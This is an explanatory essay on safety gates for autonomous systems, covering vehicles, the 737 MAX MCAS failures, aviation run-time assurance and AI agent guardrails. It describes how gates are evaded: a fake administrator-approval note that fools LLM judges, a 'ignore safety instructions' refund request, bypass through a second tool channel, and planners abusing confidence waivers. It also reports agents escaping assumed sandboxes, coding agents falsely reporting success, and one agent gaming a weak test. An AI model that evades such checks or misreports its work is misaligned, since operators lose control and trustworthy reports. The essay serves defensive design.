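# Governing autonomous systems with fixed thresholds and local checks when the true state cannot be observed

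## How a system can be governed without seeing the true state

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as email and payment services. These systems work from observations (sensor readings, logs and text), which can differ from the true state, the actual condition of the system and its surroundings. One way to govern such a system is to put a gate between the component that suggests actions and the one that carries them out. The gate tests each suggested action against the observations and lets it through only if the result meets a threshold that engineers fixed before operation began.

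The proposer is the component that suggests actions. It is often a large learned model that nobody has managed to verify. A gate is attractive because it removes the need to verify that model. People instead have to trust something much smaller, usually a formula, a threshold and a prepared response for cases that fail the check.

### Why the true state is missing

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), whose author runs the company STATE16, lists noise, occlusion, drift, latency and distribution shift (conditions unlike those in a model's training data) as reasons why a machine's estimate of the world can be wrong. In a car moving at 10 m/s, a latency of a tenth of a second puts a distance reading out by a metre. The paper calls the failure that can follow "silent" because the system keeps running at high confidence while its picture of the world is wrong. Its example is a warehouse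 robot with a stale map. The instruction to move to a pallet is harmless, the shortcut looks sensible, and the motor controller accepts the speed command, but the robot sets off down an aisle that is not clear.

Other facts become known too late. No one can be certain that a car can stop on a particular patch of road until it brakes there, and the victim of a fraudulent payment may complain weeks after the money has gone. Sometimes no signal arrives at all. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a customer-service agent in a simulated airline whose booking tools execute any well-formed request, even those the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures observed with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error, so an operator reading the log would have seen no sign of a problem.

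No instrument exists for some questions, such as whether an email contains private data. A program can search for the format of a phone number, but a sentence about a colleague's illness has no format. A second language model can read the email and judge it, but such judgments are often wrong. In Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), 23 models scored 132 short instructions on a comparable question, whether each was an ordinary user's task or a goal planted by an attacker. The best model ranked an attacker's goal above an ordinary task about 86% of the time and the worst about 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

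### One decision, step by step

For each decision, the system takes in its latest observation, and the proposer suggests an action. A component called the verifier then runs the local check, which computes a score from only the observation, the proposed action and any record of earlier actions. The gate compares the score with the fixed threshold. If the score falls on the permitted side, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the gate either blocks the action or replaces it with a fallback, a separately prepared behaviour such as braking to a stop. This cycle repeats with each new observation, many times a second in a vehicle and once per tool call in an AI agent.

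Ray writes the gate as a function that takes the history of actions carried out, the proposed action and the scores, and returns one of three decisions: allow, block, or substitute another action. *Agentao* (2026), a software layer for running AI agents, has an outcome between allowing and denying, in which a person confirms the action. In another design, Or adds escalation to a human and proposes that the system record every decision, with the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state, the active limits, the verdict and the fallback, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision after an accident.

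None of these functions takes the true state as an input, so the gate can make two kinds of error. A false approval (also called a miss) is an unsafe action that the gate lets through, and a false block is a safe action that it stops. Moving the cut-off usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

Take a vehicle that is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and half a second passes between a measurement and the moment the brakes bite. With speed *v*, braking *a* and delay *t*, the distance it needs to stop is

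*v*² / 2*a* + *vt* = 100/10 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 + 5 = 15 m.

The rule is therefore "continue only if the measured distance exceeds 15 m". The fallback is full braking.

A simpler check, whether the vehicle has already hit something, would be useless. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet collided but can no longer avoid it. A useful check has to establish that the vehicle can still avoid a crash, which depends on its stopping distance. The same rule works at other speeds if the score is the measured distance minus the stopping distance, which is 50 m at 20 m/s, and the threshold stays at zero.

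Now suppose the sensor reads 3 m too long. When the obstacle is 15 m away, the reading is 18 m, and the gate lets the vehicle continue until the reading falls to 15 m. The true distance is then 12 m. The vehicle travels 5 m during the delay, which leaves 7 m for braking when it needs 10 m. It hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s, roughly 20 km/h. All the false approvals occur in the 0.3 seconds the vehicle takes to go from 15 m to 12 m away, and each one follows the rule because the measured distance exceeds 15 m.

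An error in the other direction does much less harm. A sensor that reads 3 m too short triggers the brakes at a true distance of 18 m, and the vehicle stops with 3 m to spare.

If the engineers can be sure that the sensor never reads more than 3 m too long, they can prevent the collision by adding a margin and setting the cut-off at 18 m. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, its stopping distance is 0.95 m. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m of reliable clearance, the gate should refuse the command, regardless of the planner's confidence. But the margin works only if the error bound is correct, and that bound is itself a claim about the true state that the gate cannot check when it decides.

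### An assistant that sends email and moves money

The second example comes from Ray. An AI assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money. It must follow three policies. It must never email private data to anyone outside an approved list. Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily cap. Once the user withdraws access, it must send nothing more.

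The cap is easy to check. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, adds the proposed amount, and compares the sum with the cap. If the cap is 500 dollars and the assistant has already sent a supplier 420 today, the gate allows up to 80 dollars more. The only outside fact the gate needs is the date. Ray has it come from a trusted clock, because an assistant that could supply its own date could restart the total from zero at any time. Checking whether access has been withdrawn is even easier, because the gate only has to read one stored bit.

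For these two policies, the gate's own records contain nearly everything needed to apply the rules as written, although ten transfers of 500 dollars to ten different recipients would all pass. Half of the email policy is a lookup in the approved list, but the other half depends on whether the text contains private data, and for that the gate has only a judge's score. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the judge gives 0.2 to a message that mentions a client's diagnosis in passing, the message goes out. This is the same mistake as the sensor that reads 3 m too long, but it is worse in one respect, because the error is harder to measure. Anyone can check a distance sensor afterwards with a tape measure, whereas the judge's score can only be checked against other people's readings of the same email.

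### Where the idea comes from

Engineers built gates of this sort long before language models existed. In the 1990s the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. It was meant to make upgrades safer. Factories and armed forces kept outdated control software because a faulty replacement could halt production or cause an accident. The usual protection, several identical computers that vote, did not help, because upgrading a minority of them had no effect and any new bug in an upgraded majority would win the vote. Simplex instead lets different controllers run side by side under common safety limits. The limits are boundaries on the state of the plant, and crossing one activates a safety device, much as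 excess current trips a circuit breaker.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later summed up the principle as using simplicity to control complexity. His simplest illustration is sorting a list. A fast sorting program that nobody can verify runs first, a short verified routine checks that its output is in order, and a slow verified program sorts the list again if it is not. When a controller steers a physical machine, however, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the machine would remain within its stability margin after the command, and rejects any command that might take it outside. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep within the limits of a second one derived from the older 747.

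In aviation this approach is called run-time assurance, and it has saved lives. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The proposer here was the human pilot. The check projects the path of that one fixed recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map plus a buffer. To keep the system from interfering with competent pilots, the designers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From these tests they concluded that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than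 1.5 seconds to spare.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter in control theory as a combination of a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme. Some filters switch to the fallback at the edge of the safe region. Others compute the permitted command closest to the one proposed, which avoids jerky motion. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the same mechanism is called a shield, and according to Hobbs and colleagues it is usually used during training.

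These earlier methods mostly assumed access to the true state, which a present-day gate often lacks. Sha and colleagues explicitly assume that the plant's states are observable. Ray points out that shields assume a condition on the state that a program can check exactly. Basic run-time assurance takes the state as an input, though Hobbs and colleagues also cover extensions for disturbances and model error.

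The newest systems of this kind are the tool-call guardrails of AI agents, which vary in how much they can read directly. Reddy and colleagues' gates check a proposed booking change against the facts in the airline's database. A design by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai checks tool calls against the user's intent, which it can't read directly, and rules in plain language. That design now runs in Google Cloud's agent platform, as UMass Amherst reports in *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

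### Why engineers choose fixed rules

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, by Díaz, Kern and Olive, notes that a learned model may not behave the same way twice, even on the same input. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same input, and developers can write tests for it. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* reports that Google's developers recommend treating each policy as a software contract and rerunning automated tests whenever the prompt or the model changes. The refund test is a request that the agent ignore its safety instructions and issue the refund, which the gate can stop before any money moves.

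Hobbs and colleagues observe that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they replace the controller.

A person can also read the rules. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written company policies into gates, builds each rule from a list of 34 named conditions and stores it with the policy sentence it enforces. For example, one rule for the flight-change tool checks whether the ticket is basic economy. An auditor who doubts a refusal can trace it to the rule and then to the policy sentence.

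The proposing agent cannot change the outcome of a rule of this kind by making claims. In *NOMOS*, the rules use only facts from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, so an agent's assertion that the customer has already confirmed has no effect. *Sapien* (2026) protects the rules themselves by fixing them before the agent starts work, and so before it has read any web page or email that an attacker might have written. However, a language model drafts those rules rather than a person.

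Gates that rely on a model's judgment do not have this immunity. Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval to the text that the judges read, without changing the underlying request. With the cut-off held at 0.5, the share of violations that got through rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in that test. The note changed the judges' scores, so the attacker did not need to change the threshold.

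A rule can also be repeatable and wrong; *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Reddy and colleagues provide the best evidence both that fixed rules can help and that they can be wrong. Their four gates raised the small model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. When they audited each gate, they found that the cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the gain. It stepped in 161 times and was right every time. Another gate was right only 5% of the times it stepped in.

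## The difference between what is enforced and what is certified

The vehicle that hit the obstacle at about 20 km/h never broke its rule. Whether its gate worked depends on which of three claims we mean by "worked".

An enforced property is one the gate makes true of every run, stated only in quantities the gate can compute. For the vehicle, it is "the brakes come on as soon as the measured distance is 15 m or less", which remained true during the collision. A certified property is a claim about the true state, backed by an argument with stated assumptions and a stated residual risk. With the cut-off moved to 18 m, the engineers might claim that the vehicle will not hit a stationary obstacle as long as the sensor error, braking and delay stay within the assumed limits. They would also have to state the probability that one of these assumptions fails.

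A verified checker is a program that has been proved to do what its specification says. An engineer might prove that the code correctly computes the specified formula for stopping distance at every speed it can receive. The proof shows only that the code matches the formula, so it would still hold if the formula left out the delay before braking or if someone had mounted the sensor backwards.

| Claim | Vehicle | Payment assistant |
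|---|---|---|
| Verified checker | The program computes the stopping distance correctly | The program adds up transfers correctly |
| Enforced property | The vehicle brakes whenever the measured distance is 18 m or less | Transfers to one recipient name never total more than 500 dollars in a day |
| Certified property | The vehicle does not hit the obstacle, given bounds on sensor error, braking and delay, with a stated residual risk | No supplier gets more than 500 dollars in a day, given that no supplier has two names on the list, with a stated residual risk |

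*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines the certified property mathematically. Engineers prepare a certificate at design time that holds with probability at least 1 − η, where η is the residual risk, regardless of which component proposes the actions. When the certificate holds, a run stays safe if the gate admits only viable actions or hands over to the fallback in time.

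Other authors use "certified" differently. Ray applies it both to strict enforcement, relative to inputs the gate takes as given, and to a bound on average risk under stated statistical assumptions. In aviation, a certificate is also a legal document. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted one for the first Boeing 737 MAX model on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020). Two of these aircraft crashed within about two years, after software applied its rule to a wrong reading.

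### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they sit further forward. This changes how the nose behaves at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Regulations require the control column to become harder to pull as this angle grows, and Boeing met the requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

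According to the FAA (2020), MCAS became active when the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with airspeed according to a fixed schedule. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees per command, so a full command took about nine seconds. Like a gate, MCAS applied a fixed rule to an observation, though it was not strictly a gate because it issued its own commands instead of screening those of others.

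That observation came from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators, whose final report the FAA quotes, found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor. Nobody noticed the error during the repair, and the investigators could not establish that mechanics had tested the sensor properly when they installed it.

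A computer on the aircraft labelled each reading from the angle sensor valid or invalid, but it checked only the electrical circuit, which was intact. A miscalibrated or bent sensor therefore produced what the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data.

The pilots could counter MCAS with trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS reset when they released the switches. Five seconds later, with the sensor reading still high, it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its position. After several commands, the stabiliser was so far out of position that the crew could not hold the nose up with the column alone. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading from one sensor. The two accidents killed 346 people.

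In the FAA's account, each of these steps followed from the control law Boeing had written. The enforced property held, because MCAS pushed the nose down whenever the reported angle of attack exceeded the threshold under the set conditions. Proving that the code matched its specification would therefore not have prevented either crash.

The safety case relied on incorrect assumptions about the world, including the pilots. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed FAA guidance that assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and the investigators concluded that the assumptions about crew response, coupled with the repeated activations, were incorrect. Those assumptions might have looked sound the day before, when the crew of the aircraft's previous flight met the same fault,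 switched off the stabiliser motor and flew on to their destination. The FAA at first took that flight to show that an average crew with no warning could handle the failure. The second crash came about four months after the first. The sensor was not the only cause of the Lion Air accident, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors.

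### Comparing two sensors

The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose, and the repaired software reads both. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), if the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Boeing derived the limit from the mechanical and electrical tolerances of the sensors and from normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A tighter limit would turn MCAS off when nothing was wrong, and a looser one would let more false readings through.

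The comparison tests whether the sensors agree, which is easier to establish than whether either is right. If one reads 15 degrees and the other 4, MCAS shuts off. If they read 9 and 4, it stays on, although one of them may be wrong by 5 degrees. If both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the difference is zero. When a commenter raised the case of offsets just under the limit, the FAA replied that it had tested the aircraft with offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found it safe. The FAA considers it very unlikely that both sensors would go wrong together, since that would require, for example, two birds to damage them at the same moment and in the same way.

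When two sensors disagree, the comparison also does not show which one is wrong. Several commenters, including the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, asked for a third reading so that the system could reject one that disagreed with the other two. The FAA declined because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so switching it off is an acceptable fallback. Two readings would not be enough for a system that had to keep working after one sensor failed.

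Boeing also changed what happens when the readings pass the comparison but are wrong. MCAS may now push the nose down only once for each high-angle event, and a limit on the stabiliser's position lets the pilots control the aircraft with the column alone. The certified claim, that no single failure prevents continued safe flight and landing, therefore does not depend entirely on the 5.5-degree limit. The FAA supported this claim with analysis, simulation and flight tests. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA also required a ground test of each sensor, using a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle, to check the reading against a true value that the software does not have in flight.

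### Five premises

An engineer can see that a check passed. To conclude that the system is safe takes five premises.

1. Every action passes through the gate, and the gate applies the rule as written.
2. A passed check says something true about the actual state.
3. The threshold's error rate, estimated from past cases with known outcomes, holds in operation.
4. That error rate survives retries and long runs.
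5. Approved steps, together with the fallback, make the whole run safe.

Premise 1 is enough for the enforced property, but a certified one also requires the other four. On the Lion Air flight, the software applied its rule as written, but premise 2 was false because the reported angle was not the aircraft's angle. Premise 5 was also false, because the aircraft remained controllable after one nose-down command but not after a series of them, and the crew, who were the fallback, did not stop the series in time.

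The theorem of Wan and colleagues has a similar structure. They assume that nothing bypasses the gate, that the verifier's probability of approving a non-viable action has a known upper bound at each decision, and that the design-time certificate holds except with probability η. The probability of a safety violation over the whole run is then at most the sum of these bounds plus η. They claim only that these conditions are sufficient. An action outside the viable set has no safety guarantee, but a system that takes one may still come to no harm.

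### Rules that a gate can enforce

Premise 1 presupposes a rule that a gate can apply, which excludes some sensible rules. A gate must decide before each action, using only what has happened so far, so it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules whose violations always show up within a finite number of steps and cannot be repaired by anything that happens afterward. Ray credits Schneider with establishing in 2000 that this limit applies to monitors that watch a running program, and extends the analysis to AI agents whose actions cannot be undone.

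Ray requires a gate to be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the actions carried out never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it changes none of the proposed actions when they comply from start to finish. Soundness alone would be trivial to achieve, because a gate could block everything. Ray proves that a deterministic gate can meet both conditions for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise from its own records and the yes-or-no facts it receives from outside. Allowing the gate to substitute another action does not enlarge this class.

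The daily cap on payments passes this test. Once the supplier has received 420 of the day's 500 dollars, a transfer of 81 dollars would break the rule at that moment, and nothing the assistant did later could undo the violation. The gate is sound because it refuses such transfers, and transparent because it never alters a series of transfers that stays within the cap.

Suppose the rule is "every payment is eventually confirmed" and the agent proposes a payment. If the gate allows it and no confirmation ever comes, the run has broken the rule and the money is gone. If the gate blocks it but the agent would have confirmed it a minute later, the gate has interfered with a run that complied. The gate can never distinguish these two runs in time, because a confirmation that has not arrived may still arrive.

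The general proof works the same way. If a rule is not a safety property, at least one endless run breaks it even though every finite initial part of that run could still have been continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Transparency requires the gate to allow each of these parts, so the gate allows the whole run.

An edit automaton, a more powerful kind of monitor, can enforce the confirmation rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. Ray's gate has no such buffer. Developers who have only a gate can change the rule to "no payment without a prior confirmation", for example, or to "no second payment while the first is unconfirmed", which limits the exposure to one payment. Adding a deadline, such as "confirm within 24 hours", makes a breach visible once the time runs out, but a gate cannot block the breach at that point because it results from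 time passing, not from an action the gate could refuse.

A gate can also be unable to enforce a rule because it cannot observe what the rule refers to. "Never hit anything" is a safety property, since a collision shows in a finite history, but the vehicle's gate can check only measured distances. "Never email private data" is enforceable if something correctly determines whether each email contains private data. If a language model makes that judgment, the gate enforces only a limit on the model's score.

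An enforceable rule may still never block anything, and someone who writes a long policy would like a tool that detects such rules. Ray proves that no tool can do this for every policy in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Such counters can imitate any computer program, so the question becomes the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The question is solvable, though possibly slow to answer, in a restricted language where counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a constant. Once a counter has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, and the analysis needs to follow only one recipient however many there are. Payment caps, rate limits and "send nothing after access is withdrawn" can all be written in this restricted language.

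### Ways round the gate

The other half of premise 1 is that no action avoids the gate. Wan and colleagues state this as an assumption with three parts. First, the system executes a proposed action if it is in the verifier's approved set, and otherwise engages the fallback. Second, the proposer has no other channel to the actuators. Third, the approved set depends on nothing the proposer supplies except what is already in the verifier's own record of the run.

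The guarantee holds for any proposer, even one that knows the true state and all the sensor noise, which the verifier does not, and even if someone replaces it halfway through a run. But because the proof makes no assumptions about the proposer, it offers no protection once the proposer has a second channel. An assistant with a capped payment tool and an unrestricted web browser can log in to the bank's website and pay from there without violating the cap on the tool.

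Engineers can be mistaken about whether a barrier is in force. In 2026 AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents under test had reached outside systems from environments that the testers had wrongly assumed were isolated. The 737 MAX had a similar but less obvious fault. Boeing meant every aircraft to display a warning when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but mistakenly tied the warning to an optional cockpit gauge. The warning did not work on aircraft without the gauge, and the FAA notes that the error was discovered only after the aircraft had entered service.

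An exception may also be deliberate. On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back interrupts any command that is moving the stabiliser nose-down. The 737 MAX suspends this cut-out while MCAS is commanding the stabiliser, because pilots normally reach a high angle of attack by pulling back, so the cut-out would stop MCAS whenever it was needed. The repaired design keeps the exception, but each flight control computer now checks the other's stabiliser commands and stops erroneous ones.

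A waiver for high confidence is harder to recognise as a bypass. Suppose the vehicle's engineers, to reduce needless stops, let the planner skip the distance check whenever it reports more than 95% confidence that the road is clear. At a measured distance of 11 m, the planner identifies the obstacle as a plastic bag, reports 97%, and drives on. The waiver has changed the enforced property from "the vehicle brakes at 15 m or less" to "the vehicle brakes at 15 m or less unless the planner reports more than 95%", and the unverified planner controls the exception. A planner that always reports 99% bypasses the gate every time. Accurate reporting of the model's confidence does not help much, because the model may be confidently wrong about the same scene that misled the sensor. Or states formally that a high probability under the model's own policy does not imply that the gate should authorise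 the action.

It is safer to use confidence in the other direction, so that a report of low confidence makes the gate stricter. The set of approved actions can then only shrink, so if it contained no unsafe actions before, it still contains none. This still departs from the assumption as Wan and colleagues write it, and a proposer could stop the system from getting anything done by reporting low confidence, but it could not get an unsafe action approved that way.

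A person who can overrule a block also creates an exception. Ray counts human approval as part of the gate only by assuming that the person never approves an action that breaks the rule.

### Code invariants and assumptions that need measuring

A theorem about a gate can mix facts about its code with facts about the world. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) partly separates them. It deals with coding agents that work unattended and may falsely report success. First, a language model turns the user's goal into a sequence of steps, each with an executable test. The agent then works through the steps, and the software records the task as done only if every test on the path has run and passed.

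Deng proves that under three assumptions, a task recorded as done has met its goal. Gate soundness means that when a test passes, the condition it tests for is true. Floor enforcement means that a task cannot be recorded as done unless the tests have run and passed. Plan coverage means that the conditions together amount to the user's goal. The proof applies these assumptions in sequence. If a task is recorded as done, its tests passed, so their conditions hold and the goal is met.

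Floor enforcement is a code invariant, so a programmer can establish it by inspecting and testing the software. Plan coverage depends on what a language model writes each time, so someone has to measure how often it fails. Deng lists gate soundness as a code invariant in one passage and as an assumption to measure in another. It belongs with the assumptions, because a test can run exactly as coded and still pass a faulty program.

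Early trials showed how coverage fails. One goal called for a file named hello.py, but the plan's tests checked for hellopy.py. Another goal required a program to reject five kinds of dangerous file path, but the plan tested only for one kind of error message, and the agent passed that test with a single line of code. The gate worked as written in both cases. Deng then added an audit that compares the plan's wording with the goal's before work begins.

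In the main experiment, three models each attempted 70 tasks five times, for 1,050 runs per system. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 10 runs, or 0.95%. StateFlow, which also guides the agent through a sequence of steps but does not require the tests to pass, did so in 263 runs, or 25%. Reflexion, in which the agent criticises its own work and tries again, did so in 85, or 8%. The comparison with StateFlow is good evidence that the gate caused Goal-Autopilot's lower rate of false reports.

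Deng calls unverified claims of success "structurally impossible" under this design, and attributes the ten exceptions to failures of plan coverage. The theorem is therefore still valid, but its conclusion was false in those ten runs because they violated one of its assumptions.

The 0.95% figure also makes the system look more reliable than it is, because 928 of the 1,050 runs ended in a stall, and in 866 of those the audit had rejected the plan before the agent did anything. Users want to know how often a report of success is true. On the 20 small programming tasks, the system reported success 85 times and was right in 80. On the 50 tasks drawn from real software projects, it reported success five times and was wrong every time. A stall does less damage than a false report, and Deng argues that accepting more stalls to get fewer false reports suits unattended work. Still, users could not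 rely on the system's reports of success on the harder tasks.

### What an aviation standard requires

Aviation engineers have a standard for separating a gate from an untrusted component, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies mainly to unmanned aircraft that contain a "complex function", meaning any component not developed under the accepted rules for aviation software and hardware, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf car part.

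The designer must build four trusted components around the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold, one or more recovery functions provide the fallback, and a switch selects which function controls the output. Several mandatory requirements on the switch amount to a no-bypass rule. The switch may take instructions only from the safety monitor, the function the monitor selects must be the only source of the output, and there must be exactly one source at all times.

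F3269 uses two limits where the vehicle example had one. Crossing the inner limit, the trigger threshold, activates a recovery function. If the aircraft also crosses the outer limit, the whole arrangement has failed. The gap between the limits must leave enough time for the recovery, so the designer must quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the manoeuvre. The designer sets both limits in advance, although a limit may be a formula whose value changes in flight.

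The designer must also work out where the protection applies. ASTM defines coverage as the operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe:

coverage = (conditions with a working monitor) ∩ (conditions with a working recovery).

Suppose a drone's monitor needs a satellite signal and its parachute needs 40 m of height. Coverage is then the airspace above 40 m that has a signal. The designer has to add another recovery function for take-off and landing, and keep the drone out of areas without a signal. The standard's claims are limited to flight within the coverage.

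Some requirements address the kind of sensor error that triggered MCAS. The input manager must check all data for consistency, comparing independent measurements with known models of how the aircraft behaves. A reading of 15 degrees from a miscalibrated angle sensor can pass a simple range check because the angle is possible, but comparing it with a second sensor might expose the error. The input manager must also report the accuracy and delay of its outputs. F3269 sets no numerical limits for these requirements, and it recommends but does not require an acceptable rate of false alarms. The designer must set the limits in the aircraft's own specification and then show that the aircraft meets them.

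Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that drafted the standard, caution in *ASTM F3269* that run-time assurance bounds the complex function but does not certify it. Engineers can certify the components that bound it, and these need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. If an error in a neural-network autopilot could destroy the aircraft, for example, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the strictest level.

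For systems built on machine learning, regulators may also want evidence about the learned component. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines a neural network that uses a camera to guide an unmanned aircraft down the middle of a runway. Guidelines from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency list numerous assurance objectives that developers must meet to get such a system certified. The paper combines a statistical analysis of the system with a monitor that runs during operation. A monitor that receives only the network's estimate of the centre line can enforce a limit on the aircraft's estimated distance from that line. Checking whether the estimate matches the painted line requires tests in which the line's actual position is known.

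## What a local check can say about the true state

Premise 2 is that a passed check establishes something true about the actual state. How much it establishes depends on the kind of check, and gates use four kinds.

| Kind of check | A pass establishes | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on an estimated quantity | The estimate is on the permitted side | Whether the estimate is right |
| Agreement between measurements | The readings fit one another | Whether they share an error |
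| Certificate from the proposer | The evidence meets conditions that imply a stated fact | Whether the sensors are right, and any danger outside the stated fact |
| Score of a learned judge | The judge gave a high score | Whether the score follows the property at all |

### Limits on an estimated quantity

The vehicle's 15 m rule applies to an estimated distance, so what we can infer about the road from a pass depends on how wrong that estimate can be. The payment cap is an easier case because the gate keeps the running total itself.

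Access to the true state matters just as much in robotics. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots. Some are true-or-false tests of whether an object ended up where it should. These tests need the object's exact position, which a simulator can supply but a camera can only estimate, so they are confined to simulation. Even there, they cover only the final state, so a robot that puts the cup on the shelf passes even if it knocked a plate to the floor on the way.

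Many checks measure a stand-in for the property that matters. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a gripper reading to check whether a robot arm is holding an object. The system, tested mostly in simulation, supervises the arm while a language model writes the arm's control program one step at a time. A language model also judges whether each step worked, but one fixed rule can overturn its approval. A step that should leave the arm holding an object fails if the gripper has been told to close and its reading is below 0.03, which suggests that the fingers have closed on nothing.

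The cut-off of 0.03 came from gripper readings in earlier runs on the same benchmark, and the paper acknowledges that the rule can be wrong. The rule caught an empty grasp that the language model had accepted, but in three of the 75 failed trials of one version of the system, it overturned a grasp that had lifted the bowl. Fingers closed on something thin can give almost the same reading as fingers closed on nothing, and when the readings match, no cut-off can tell the two apart. The rule does not apply to a step's last permitted attempt, so an empty grasp can still get through there if the language model approves it.

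### Agreement between measurements

The repaired 737 MAX compares two readings of the same angle. Electricity grids use a more general version of this check, because their meters measure different quantities that are linked by physics. Operators need the voltage angle at each substation, which is how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of a reference. Most meters measure the power flowing on the lines, so operators have to calculate the angles from those flows.

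Take three substations, each joined to the other two by a line. One serves as the reference, with angle zero, and the others have unknown angles *x*₁ and *x*₂. In suitably chosen units, and to a good approximation, the flow on a line equals the difference between the angles at its ends. Three meters should therefore read

*z*₁ = *x*₁, *z*₂ = *x*₂, *z*₃ = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

In matrix form this is *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and *e* is the measurement error. Because there are three readings and only two unknowns, the readings can be inconsistent. The operator uses least squares to compute the estimate *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*, whose predicted readings *Hx̂* come closest to the actual ones. The residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The readings pass if the length of the residual is below a fixed threshold.

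In this small grid the length of the residual is |*z*₁ − *z*₂ − *z*₃| / √3, so the test checks whether the third reading equals the difference between the first two. Suppose the true angles are 5 and 3 and the threshold is 1.

| Meters | Readings | Estimated angles | Length of residual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 0 | Pass |
| First reads 3 too high | 8, 3, 2 | 7, 4 | 1.7 | Fail |
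| First and third read 3 too high | 8, 3, 5 | 8, 3 | 0 | Pass |

The estimate is further from the truth with two wrong meters than with one, yet the alarm does not go off. This is because the two wrong readings are exactly what those meters would show if the first angle really were 8.

The same thing happens in a grid of any size. Suppose the errors added to the readings have the form *Hc*, where *c* is any shift in the angles. The new estimate is

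(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

and the new residual is

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*.

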